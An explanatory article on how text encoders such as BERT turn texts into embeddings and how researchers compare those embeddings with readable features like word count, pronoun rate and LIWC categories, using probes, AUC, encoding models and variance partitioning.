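# Explaining Text Encoders with Readable Features: What Length, Pronouns and LIWC Categories Show and Miss

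## What are text encoders, word-count features and separability?

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The list has the same length whether the text is one line or ten pages. Similar texts tend to get similar embeddings, so a computer can search and sort documents by comparing their embeddings numerically. Psychologists and social scientists also use embeddings to ask whether two authors, or two groups such as depressed and other speakers, write or speak differently.

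A simple program can often tell the groups apart from the embeddings alone. It is much harder to find out why, because a typical embedding consists of several hundred unnamed numbers. Word-counting software produces cruder output, such as the number of words in a text or the share of them that are pronouns, but anyone can check it by hand. Quantities like these are readable features, meaning that people defined them and a stated rule computes them from the text. One way to learn what an encoder's embeddings contain is to compare them with such features.

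### From a text to one vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the Google model of that name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and is still the usual starting point for explaining encoders. A common word is a single token, but other words are split. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and an "ing" marked as continuing a word.

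Each token then gets a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. Twelve layers revise these vectors in turn, each adding information from the tokens on both sides. So by the last layer, "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. The network learns to do this by filling in gaps. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the surrounding words.

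A text of fifty tokens now has fifty vectors, and pooling reduces them to one. Mean pooling averages them. If three tokens had the two-number vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), the embedding would be (2, 2). Another option is to use the final vector of a special classification token, CLS, which BERT places in front of every text. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that without further training this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, since BERT's original training used it only to judge whether one passage followed another. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that this makes it a natural summary in such models.

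Researchers have not settled on which pooling method is best. According to *LMK > CLS* (2026), many recent search models use the CLS vector, and others do about as well with the mean. *EmbeddingGemma* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compared several pooling methods on one Google model. Mean pooling scored highest, but by a point or less on the benchmark average.

To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors (length in the geometric sense, the square root of the sum of squares):

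cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because cosine depends only on direction. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

### General models and similarity models

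BERT's gap-filling task doesn't reward a high cosine between two sentences that mean the same thing, so its cosines can be a poor guide to similarity in meaning. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested this on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It measured how closely the rank order of the cosines matched that of the ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Plain BERT's CLS vector averaged 29, and mean pooling of the same model averaged 55. Averaged GloVe vectors, an older method that gives every word one vector regardless of context, scored higher than both, at 61.

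Reimers and Gurevych then trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. This took less than 20 minutes, and the resulting model scored 75. Its vectors were arranged differently even though its architecture was almost the same, so a finding about one encoder may not hold for another, even a closely related one.

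Most similarity training today is contrastive. The network processes many matching pairs at once, such as questions and their answers. For each question, training raises the cosine with the right answer relative to the cosines with the answers to the other questions. In the basic form, each candidate answer gets a weight of exp(cosine/τ), where τ is a small constant, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's share of the total weight. A pair with a high cosine can still produce a large loss if the wrong answers score just as high.

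Many of the strongest encoders now start from a large generative model that engineers adapt in this way. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, tested whether the generative design explains their strength. They built BERT-style and generative models of equal size, trained them on equal data, and gave both the same contrastive training. The BERT-style models did better on average in English and in Japanese. A generative model that had already trained on about 10 trillion tokens beat both, so the advantage seems to come mostly from the earlier training. Okada and colleagues use "encoder" only for the BERT-style family, but in the wider sense, any network that turns a text into one vector is a text encoder.

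The interpretation of a cosine depends on whether it comes from a general model or a similarity model. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, computed the average cosine between random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. On the same comments, the average was 0.924 with mean-pooled vectors from DeBERTa, a general model, but 0.111 and 0.520 with mpnet and BGE, two encoders with similarity training. DeBERTa's vectors lie in a narrow region of the space, so even randomly paired comments have a high cosine.

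*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses the cosine between human-written texts and versions polished by language models to check that the polishing preserved their meaning. The cosine was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, but the polishing also cut the variation in writing complexity between texts by 21 to 50%. A high cosine evidently doesn't rule out a marked change of style. Judging how high 0.95 is also requires a baseline, namely the cosine that the same encoder gives for unrelated texts.

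### How LIWC counts words

The best-known source of readable features in psychology is LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. In 1980s studies of writing and health, the psychologist James Pennebaker had people write for 15 minutes a day, over three or four days, about a traumatic or stressful event. He and his colleagues later built LIWC to automate part of the analysis of such essays, as Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) recount in *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text*, a review of 43 studies that used the program. Earlier versions include those of 2007 and 2015. The current one, LIWC-22, came out in February 2022, and the latest update listed in LIWC's *Release Notes* is from August 2025.

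LIWC has more than 100 built-in dictionaries, one for each category. Each dictionary is a list of words, word stems, emoticons and similar items. The program compares every word of a text with these lists and reports the percentage of words in each category. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words, which scores 5.0% on positive emotion. A word can belong to several categories, as "celebrate" does by counting towards both positive emotion and achievement. Some categories also contain others, so every anger word is also a negative-emotion word.

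The sentence "I think my sister and I will miss you badly" has ten words. Three of them ("I", "my", "I") are first-person singular, so that category scores 30%. Adding "you" makes four pronouns, so the pronoun category scores 40%. Because the pronoun category includes the first-person singular words, the two scores will tend to rise and fall together across texts, whatever the writers are like. LIWC reports word count as a raw number, here 10, rather than a percentage.

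Pronouns are function words, as are "and", "will", "the" and "to". This small set of words holds sentences together, while content words such as "sister" and "miss" carry the topic. Psychologists are particularly interested in function words because people use them whatever the topic. They can also reveal things that aren't obvious. According to *How It Works*, people with more confidence and higher status tend to say "you" more and "me" less.

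A ten-word sentence can show the arithmetic, but it is too short to describe its writer. One "I" is 10% of a ten-word reply and 0.5% of a 200-word one, so percentages from short texts vary widely. LIWC's guidance is to treat results from texts under 25 to 50 words with some scepticism. The program also ignores context, so it counts "mad" as an anger word even in "he's mad for her".

LIWC also produces four summary scores, for analytical thinking, clout (confidence and status), authenticity and emotional tone. These combine other categories, but LIWC's makers have not fully published the formulas, so outsiders can recount pronouns but cannot recompute a clout score. Sajadi and colleagues call the summary scores the only non-transparent part of the program. Until a fix in October 2024, the scores could also change depending on which categories the user had selected for the analysis. The unpublished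 formulas are a drawback when explaining an encoder, whose own numbers are also opaque.

Researchers have done little to check how well the ordinary LIWC categories measure what they are named for. Of the 43 studies in the review by Sajadi and colleagues, all from software engineering, 26 did not formally evaluate LIWC. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, found that direct evaluations of the claims made for the program came almost exclusively from its originators and proponents. None of this affects the counts themselves, such as a pronoun rate, even if their psychological meaning is in doubt.

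### Separability and AUC

Separability is how well a simple classifier can use embeddings to tell two groups of texts apart. The classifier is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on some of the texts and then score the others. They have to use separate texts because a classifier with 768 weights can fit almost any labels on a few dozen texts, even if the labels are random.

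The usual measure of separability is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the cutoff moves. It equals the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Here are six invented texts, three by depressed speakers and three by others.

| Speaker | Classifier's score | Words in the text |
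|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 0.9 | 220 |
| Depressed | 0.7 | 180 |
| Depressed | 0.4 | 90 |
| Other | 0.6 | 150 |
| Other | 0.3 | 80 |
| Other | 0.2 | 60 |

There are nine ways to pair a depressed speaker with another speaker. In eight of them the depressed speaker has the higher score; the exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

AUC does not depend on the relative size of the groups, an advantage that *Flow Cytometric Single-Cell Identification of Populations in Synthetic Bacterial Communities* mentions for sorting bacteria and that also holds for texts. If 5% of speakers are depressed, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

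Ranking the six texts by the word counts in the last column puts them in the same order as the classifier does, so it gives the same AUC of 0.89 without a neural network.

### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose a classifier uses embeddings to separate depressed speakers from others at AUC 0.85. This could be because the embeddings encode depression, or because the depressed speakers in this collection talked for longer and said "I" more often. Length and pronoun rate are surface cues, meaning features that are visible in the wording or form of a text and may predict a label without being what the label is about. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) raises the same worry about cosine scores, which may reflect shared meaning or come mainly from superficial traits such as shared words.

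Liu and Shu found this problem in an earlier analysis by Liu, in which conservatives on Reddit seemed to start writing more alike after late 2022 while liberals changed far less. They traced most of that contrast to changes in comment length. Not all surface cues are equally suspect, however. Extra length might be an accident of how the interviews went, whereas frequent use of "I" might be part of how depressed people talk.

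Someone who calls such a result "just length" could mean that length is present in the embedding, so that one can estimate the text's length from the vector alone. A probe, a small model that predicts a feature from embeddings, can test this. Presence is a weak claim, because even an exact record of length won't help tell the groups apart if both write texts of the same length.

Or the critic could mean that length accounts for the separation. That requires the groups to differ in length and the separation to shrink when that difference is removed, for instance by comparing only texts of about equal length. If the AUC drops from 0.85 to 0.55 in that comparison, length accounts for most of the separation. If it stays at 0.83, length accounts for very little of it, even if the embeddings encode length precisely.

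The last claim is that the model relies on length, meaning that its score would change if the length changed and everything else stayed the same. An explanation is faithful if it names what the model relies on. Length can account for a separation without the model relying on it. For example, longer texts have more full stops, and the classifier's score may depend on those. Comparing texts of equal length would then lower the AUC, but adding words without a full stop would not change the score. A classifier can also respond to length when the groups do not differ in it, in which case the response only adds noise. Testing reliance requires changing the text and running the model again. This is difficult with ordinary prose, because shortening a text also removes some of its content.

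## How can an encoder's vectors be compared with features people can read?

Comparing an encoder with a set of readable features starts with two tables that have one row per text. One holds the embeddings, which for BERT are 768 columns of unnamed numbers, and the other holds features such as word count, pronoun rate and the other LIWC percentages. Researchers then look for statistical relations between the tables, and their methods differ mainly in whether they predict the features from the embeddings or the embeddings from the features. The direction matters because a feature that is easy to predict from the embeddings may still account for very little of their variation. None of these methods changes the texts, so none can establish that a model relies on a feature.

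### One dimension at a time

The simplest method is to compute the correlation, r, between one dimension of the embedding and one readable feature. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance that a straight line accounts for. If dimension 12 correlates with word count at 0.6, length accounts for 36% of the variance in that dimension.

The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 768 dimensions and 100 LIWC categories there are 76,800 of them, and about 3,840 would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 even if the two tables had nothing to do with each other. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which brings it down to about 0.00000065 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less severe. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which

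p(k) ≤ (k/m) × q

where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false findings that the researcher will tolerate. The first k pairs then count as findings. If q is 0.05 and 2,000 pairs pass, roughly 100 of them at most should be false. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, applied this correction to eight planned comparisons of what LIWC features add to depression classifiers. Even eight tests give chance some room.

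A correlation can pass the correction and still be small. With 10,000 texts, an r of 0.02 has a p-value just under 0.05 but accounts for only 0.04% of the variance.

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, went looking for the dimensions that carry particular properties of language. They had a Google model write 1,000 sentence pairs for each property, with the two sentences differing in one respect only, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". Each dimension of the mean-pooled embedding then got an importance score for each property:

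importance = 0.6 × P + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

P comes from the p-value of a test of whether the dimension shifts consistently between the two sentences of a pair. M is the mutual information between the dimension's value and the sentence's position in the pair, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. R is the dimension's weight in a logistic regression that keeps only the 20 most useful dimensions. Karwa and Singh rescaled all three to run from 0 to 1.

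For negation, BERT's dimension 544 scored 0.9987. Karwa and Singh did not correct for multiple tests because they used the p-values to weight dimensions, not to accept or reject anything. That is defensible for a ranking, but the rescaling makes the size of the scores hard to interpret. For example, the best dimension for synonyms scored 0.8751 even though the shift test found no significant dimension for synonyms. Their follow-up check is more informative. Using only the top-ranked dimensions, a classifier told the two sentences apart 93% of the time for negation, 70% for synonyms and 50% for unrelated sentences, which is no better than guessing.

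Checking dimensions one at a time can also miss a feature that is spread across many of them. Suppose an embedding has 100 uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, and their sum gives the text's length exactly. Each dimension then has a correlation of only 0.1 with length. A suitable rotation of the space would put length into a single dimension without changing the cosine between any two texts. So a weak correlation in every dimension is poor evidence that the encoder has lost a feature.

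### Decoding probes

A decoding probe avoids this problem by using all the dimensions together. For a numerical feature y, such as word count, the usual choice is a ridge regression. It predicts ŷ = b + w · x from the embedding x, and picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α|w|²

The second term penalises large weights, so the regression is less likely to fit accidents of the sample. Researchers choose α by trying several values on texts that they set aside. They then measure success on new texts with

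R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. An R² of 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On new texts R² can also fall below 0, if the regression does worse than that. For a feature with categories, such as the identity of a speaker, a classifier takes the place of the regression and accuracy or AUC takes the place of R². Some of the earliest probes of sentence embeddings decoded sentence length in this way.

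A high score shows that a simple formula can recover the feature from the embedding. The score may partly reflect what the probe learned, though, since a flexible enough probe with enough training data can work out almost anything from a vector that preserves the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "cat" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared. Because the tags mean nothing, a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

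| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help.

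Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probe had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which alone could explain its higher accuracy.

Another worry is that the probe succeeds by way of a correlated feature. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a vector that records only which word it is will look rich in grammar. The obvious remedy is to probe a baseline, such as the plain word vector, and subtract its score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can go badly wrong. Imagine a vector that records the part of speech only where the word leaves it open, as with "run".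 It would score below the baseline, because such words are a minority, and the subtraction would give a negative result for a vector full of grammatical information. Their alternative is to give the baseline B to both probes:

conditional score = Perf([B; x]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance, [B; x] is the baseline and the vector placed end to end, and 0 is a row of zeros in place of the vector. This measures only what the vector adds to the baseline. In ELMo, plain subtraction showed information about part of speech falling from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the input word vectors already supplied. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trends across layers.

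The same design suits the depression example. If B is word count and the probe predicts who is depressed, the conditional score measures how much the embedding adds to a prediction from word count alone.

A probe's result may also have nothing to do with training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It warns that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder is therefore a useful control. A probe for length could easily do well on the untrained copy, since even a random network processes more tokens for a longer text.

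### How the extraction method moves a feature

Probing results also depend on how the researcher obtained the vectors. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested this with 58 features of English words, including frequency, concreteness, emotional tone and the age at which people learn the word. Most of the values came from human ratings or behavioural experiments. They used ridge regression to probe every layer of ten models on about 10,000 words. Five models were of the BERT type, and five were generative models with up to 32 billion parameters.

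Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in the fixed sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 sentences from web text. Context improved the results for all 58 features, with a median gain of 0.112 in selectivity. It also changed where in the network the features seemed to sit. Isolated words produced sharper peaks in later layers, whereas with context the probes kept 80 to 90% of their best selectivity through large parts of the network. The extraction method affected the results about as much as the choice of model did.

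Some of the pattern held up. With the averaged vectors, frequency and similar properties were most accessible in earlier layers, and emotional tone and concreteness in later ones. To compare this ordering across models, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed a centre of mass for each feature, the average layer position weighted by how far each layer's selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. The resulting orderings correlated above 0.30 between every pair of models, and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type.

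The best layer by selectivity was never the last one, whose vectors many researchers use by default, but this finding depends partly on the score. Tikhomirova and Wulff define selectivity as the R² for the real values minus the R² after shuffling the values among the words. In the BERT-type models, the last fifth of the layers held 7% of the best positions by selectivity and 30% by plain R². Both counts use the same probes, so the difference comes entirely from the shuffled runs. Their control also differs from Hewitt and Liang's, in which a word kept the same random tag in training and testing, so memorising the tag helped. Here each word appears only once, and shuffled values can't be predicted for new words. The shuffled R² was always negative, as low as −0.58, so subtracting it raises the score. For example, an R² of 0.40 becomes a selectivity of 0.50 if the shuffled R² is −0.10.

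These were vectors of single words, and whole texts may behave differently. A probe meant to explain a particular separation between groups of texts has to use the same layer and pooling as the classifier, because a feature that is easy to decode from layer 8 may have little to do with a result from layer 12.

### Encoding probes

Decoding scores for different features aren't on the same scale. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Decodability* with wav2vec2, a model that turns recorded speech into vectors. At the best layer for each task, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone (the speech sound) with 70.3%, both averaged over the classes. This gap doesn't show that the voice matters more to the model than the sounds, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, and a small but clear trace of the speaker in the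 vectors would be enough for a high score.

Their encoding probe runs the regression in the other direction. It takes all the readable features together and reconstructs the vector from them. The error measure is the unexplained variance,

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

where SS_res is the sum of squared differences between the real and reconstructed vectors, and SS_tot is the sum of squared differences between the real vectors and their average. The next step is ablation, in which the researcher removes one group of features, fits the regression again and records how far UV rises. If all features together leave 0.60 of the variance unexplained, and the figure without the speaker's identity is 0.63, the speaker's unique contribution is 0.03. Every feature now has a score in the same unit, a share of the variance in the vectors.

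Shen and colleagues used 100 hours of read audiobooks. They sampled about 230,000 short frames of sound for the speech models and about 180,000 tokens for BERT, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. Repeating the sampling with ten other random seeds hardly changed the results. In the basic wav2vec2 model, removing either the acoustic features, such as pitch and loudness, or the phonetic ones raised UV more than removing the speaker's identity did, at every layer. Speaker identity thus contributed less, even though it had the higher decoding score. Decoding scores and contributions differed even more in a version that they had trained further to identify speakers. Its top layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information, and phonetic features contributed almost nothing to them, yet a decoding probe could still recover phones from those layers with reasonable accuracy.

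For BERT, Shen and colleagues compared lexical and syntactic features. The lexical block was a fastText vector of 100 numbers, which is the same for a word wherever it occurs. The syntactic block contained part of speech, grammatical role, position in the sentence, depth in the syntax tree, the tree's total depth and the total number of words in the utterance. Removing either block raised UV, and removing the lexical block raised it more. They conclude that the two contribute independently, so BERT's apparent encoding of syntax isn't just a by-product of encoding the words.

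The result is convincing within its limits, but "syntactic" is a loose name for a block that includes utterance length. A linear regression from the lexical block's fastText vectors predicted total word count with an R² of only 0.009, so any contribution length makes to BERT's vectors is counted as syntactic. The lexical block also captures the words imperfectly. It predicted part of speech with 63% accuracy, although the word alone is enough to determine part of speech in most cases. Some of the contribution attributed to syntax could therefore come from word identity that the 100 numbers failed to capture. Ablating word count and part of speech one at a time would help separate these possibilities.

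A block's measured contribution also depends on its size. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical vectors in their wav2vec2 analysis from 100 numbers to 25, the block kept about 57% of its contribution, and with 10 numbers it kept about 29%. They advise caution in ranking different blocks and put more trust in comparisons of the same block across models. The same caution applies to comparing 100 LIWC categories with word count, which is a single number. In the speech models, shuffling a block's rows gave nearly the same curves as deleting the block, so the results were not just an effect of the regression having fewer columns.

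These were vectors of single tokens and frames, with no pooling. Differences between neighbouring words account for much of the variance in such vectors, and mean pooling averages out many of those differences. Length could well account for a larger share of the variance in pooled embeddings, so the BERT result doesn't show how much length affects the embedding of a whole text.

### Fitting distances

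Searching and sorting with embeddings depends on how far apart texts are, and metric-learning encoding models explain those distances directly. For each pair of texts, the method lists the features on which they differ and gives each feature a weight. In the simple version, the predicted squared distance is the sum of the weights of the differing features:

D²(i, j) = Σ w_f × δ_f(i, j)

Here δ_f is 1 if texts i and j differ on feature f and 0 if they agree. A regression fits weights of zero or more so that the predictions are as close as possible to the real squared distances between the embeddings. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for question or statement and 0.2 for tense. "He smiles" and "Who smiled?" differ on both, so those two features predict a squared distance of 0.8. "He smiles" and "He smiled" differ only in tense, so the prediction is 0.2.

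Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, applied this method to the CLS vectors of artificial sentences. One set had 7,680 sentences and 14 features, including whether a relative clause was attached to the subject ("The woman who sees the princess admires the actress") or to the object. They measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values, while respecting its correlation with the other features, and recording how much worse the predicted distances became. The importance of relative-clause attachment rose about a thousandfold at layer 5. A decoding probe's AUC for this feature was at ceiling in every layer, so the probe would have missed the change.

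In an untrained BERT, used as a control, the importance of each feature stayed nearly constant from layer to layer. Twenty-five copies of BERT trained from different random starting points gave the same ranking of the main features in the simplest set of sentences. Fitting the model to one dimension at a time revealed groups of dimensions in layer 5 that responded mainly to a single feature, such as tense. Individual dimensions are therefore sometimes meaningful, though most layers showed less of this specialisation.

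*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2024) used importance profiles to compare BERT with GPT-2 and Mamba, two generative models with different designs. Comparing raw distances can show that two layers are alike, but not why. With the profiles, the researchers traced a split between Mamba's lower and upper layers to one feature, the word's position in the sentence, whose importance jumped at around layer 10.

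The method needs some adjustment for ordinary texts. Recording only whether two texts differ on a feature works for tense, but it treats texts of 200 and 201 words as differing in length as much as texts of 20 and 200 words. Using the size of the difference would fix this. The simple version also assumes that features don't interact. Finally, Jalouzot and colleagues could design sentences in which most features were only weakly correlated, but researchers can't do this with interviews or Reddit comments.

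### The direction that separates the groups

An encoding probe covers all the variance in the embeddings, and most of that may have nothing to do with depression. A more direct way to explain the separation between two groups is to examine the one direction along which the classifier separates them. In a logistic regression, the weights w give that direction. The weighted sum s = w · x turns each held-out text's embedding x into a single score, which the researcher can correlate with word count, pronoun rate and other readable features. This reduces 768 outcomes to one and removes most of the multiple-testing problem.

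It is safer to work with the scores than with the weights themselves. Suppose that one dimension contains a useful signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the second dimension gets a large weight although it carries no signal. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* deals with this problem in brain recordings by means of the Haufe transformation, which for a single direction is

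a = Σₓ w / var(s)

where Σₓ is the table of covariances between the dimensions. The result reflects how each dimension varies together with the score. In the example the noise dimension gets a value of zero, as it should.

If depressed speakers talk for longer, any score that separates the groups will correlate with length across the whole collection, even if it depends on something else. Computing the correlation within each group avoids this problem. For the six invented texts in the table of classifier scores and word counts, the correlation is 0.99 overall and at least 0.99 within each group. Within the groups, the score rises by about 0.004 with each extra word. The depressed speakers' texts are 67 words longer on average, so length accounts for about 0.27 of the 0.30 gap between the groups' average scores.

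Correlations in real data are lower. Liu and Shu correlated the logarithm of each Reddit comment's length with the cosine between the comment's vector and the average direction of all the comments. The correlation was 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. The average direction is common to the whole collection and does not separate groups, but the calculation is the same for a direction that does.

Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, use a similar check on two-dimensional maps of political texts. Their vectors are counts of three-letter sequences, not the output of a neural encoder. They correlate each axis of the map with text length, sentence length, word length, sentiment and a few other features, and treat low correlations as a sign that the map doesn't merely reflect document length or formality. A low correlation is only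 moderately reassuring, because a curved relation can also produce one, for instance if the longest and shortest texts sit at one end of the axis and the medium ones at the other.

### Dividing up shared variance

Readable features overlap, and one correlation per feature hides this. Suppose that length alone explains 0.45 of the variance in the scores along a class direction, pronoun rate alone explains 0.35, and a regression on both explains 0.50. The separate figures add up to 0.80, so the two features must be explaining much of the same variance. Variance partitioning finds out how much:

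unique to length = R²(both) − R²(pronouns) = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15

unique to pronouns = R²(both) − R²(length) = 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05

shared = R²(length) + R²(pronouns) − R²(both) = 0.45 + 0.35 − 0.50 = 0.30

The three parts add up to 0.50, so half of the variance is unexplained. Figures like these would arise, for example, if length and pronoun rate correlated at about 0.62.

The shared 0.30 can't be assigned to either feature alone. Perhaps the scores follow length, and pronoun rate correlates with them only because people who talk longer say "I" more often. The scores could equally follow pronoun rate, with length correlating only because it rises with pronoun use, or both features could follow from something else, such as how personal the interview became. All three explanations fit the R² values. A researcher who enters length into the regression first will credit it with 0.45 and pronouns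 with 0.05. If pronouns are entered first, they get 0.35 and length gets 0.15. Both calculations are correct, but a paper that reports only one can make whichever feature was entered first look like the main explanation.

Ablation has the opposite weakness, since it counts only the variance that no other feature explains. Removing length lowers R² by 0.15 and removing pronouns lowers it by 0.05, so both look minor even though together they explain half the variance. Removing both at once shows their combined contribution, and Shen and colleagues include joint ablations for this reason.

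The shared part can be negative, which a picture of two overlapping circles can't show. Suppose that length explains 0.30 of the variance in the scores, and a second feature explains none by itself but correlates with length at 0.5. Together they explain 0.40, so the formula gives a shared part of −0.10. The second feature helps because it accounts for variation in length that is unrelated to the scores.

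Brain researchers use the same formulas to compare sets of features that predict neural activity, and they have had to deal with noisy estimates. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) sets negative R² values to zero, because a negative share of variance has no meaning. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) tests each part of the partition by shuffling the data 1,000 times to break the link between predictions and brain responses, recomputing the partition each time. It shuffles in blocks because neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other. If each speaker contributed several texts, the shuffling should likewise move all of a speaker's texts together. Otherwise, a unique contribution of 0.05 could look far more certain than it is.

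More texts of the same kind would make the 0.30 more precise, but wouldn't show how to divide it between length and pronoun rate. For that, a researcher needs texts in which the two are less correlated, such as long interviews with few pronouns and short ones with many.

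## How does the length of a text get into its embedding?

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) found in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* that mean-pooled embeddings retain some information about a text's length, even though mean pooling divides by the number of tokens. They sorted 200,000 Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words into eight bands by length, then used a small neural network to predict the band from the sentence's vector alone. Always guessing the most common band would be right 20.1% of the time.

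Some of the vectors came from an LSTM autoencoder, a network that reads a sentence word by word, compresses it into one vector and learns to reproduce the sentence from that vector. With enough dimensions, these vectors predicted the right length band 82 to 87% of the time, which is unsurprising because a network can hardly reproduce a sentence without information about its length. But plain averages of word2vec vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of context, also predicted the right band 45 to 65% of the time.

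Adi and colleagues found that the main cue to a sentence's length was the norm, or size, of its average word vector, which shrank as sentences got longer. Words typical of long sentences seem to contribute little, since accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, made length one of ten probing tasks. They used sentences of 5 to 28 words from books, in six length bands, with 100,000 sentences to train each probe. Another task was to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe could predict depth fairly well from length alone. To prevent this, they sampled sentences so that length and depth were uncorrelated. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a tree only five levels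 deep. The precaution worked, since a classifier given only the length scored 18.1% on tree depth, against 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth.

On the length task, always guessing the same length band scored 20%, and averaged word vectors scored 66.6%. The results for two kinds of network depended heavily on what the network was trained to do.

| Training task | LSTM, maximum over words | Convolutional network |
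|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 73.3% | 90.3% |
| Reproducing the sentence | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Translating it | 78.5–80.1% | 84.8–89.6% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 71.7% | 73.8% |

The length of a text could be predicted from the untrained convolutional network's embeddings nine times out of ten. Training the network on sentence pairs made length harder to predict, presumably because the number of words is of little use in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

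Conneau and colleagues also found that length accuracy fell while their translation models were still improving. Embeddings with high length accuracy tended to do worse on most practical tasks, such as classifying sentiment or rating similarity, across the more than 40 sets they compared. They suggest that models lose this superficial feature as they learn deeper ones. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, found an exception. Among 11 encoders, averaged ELMo vectors were the most accurate on length, at 89.3%, and versions of ELMo also came first on five of nine classification tasks. An encoder that was second to last on length came last on four of the nine. The negative correlation seems to depend on which encoders are compared.

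### Why averages of long texts look alike

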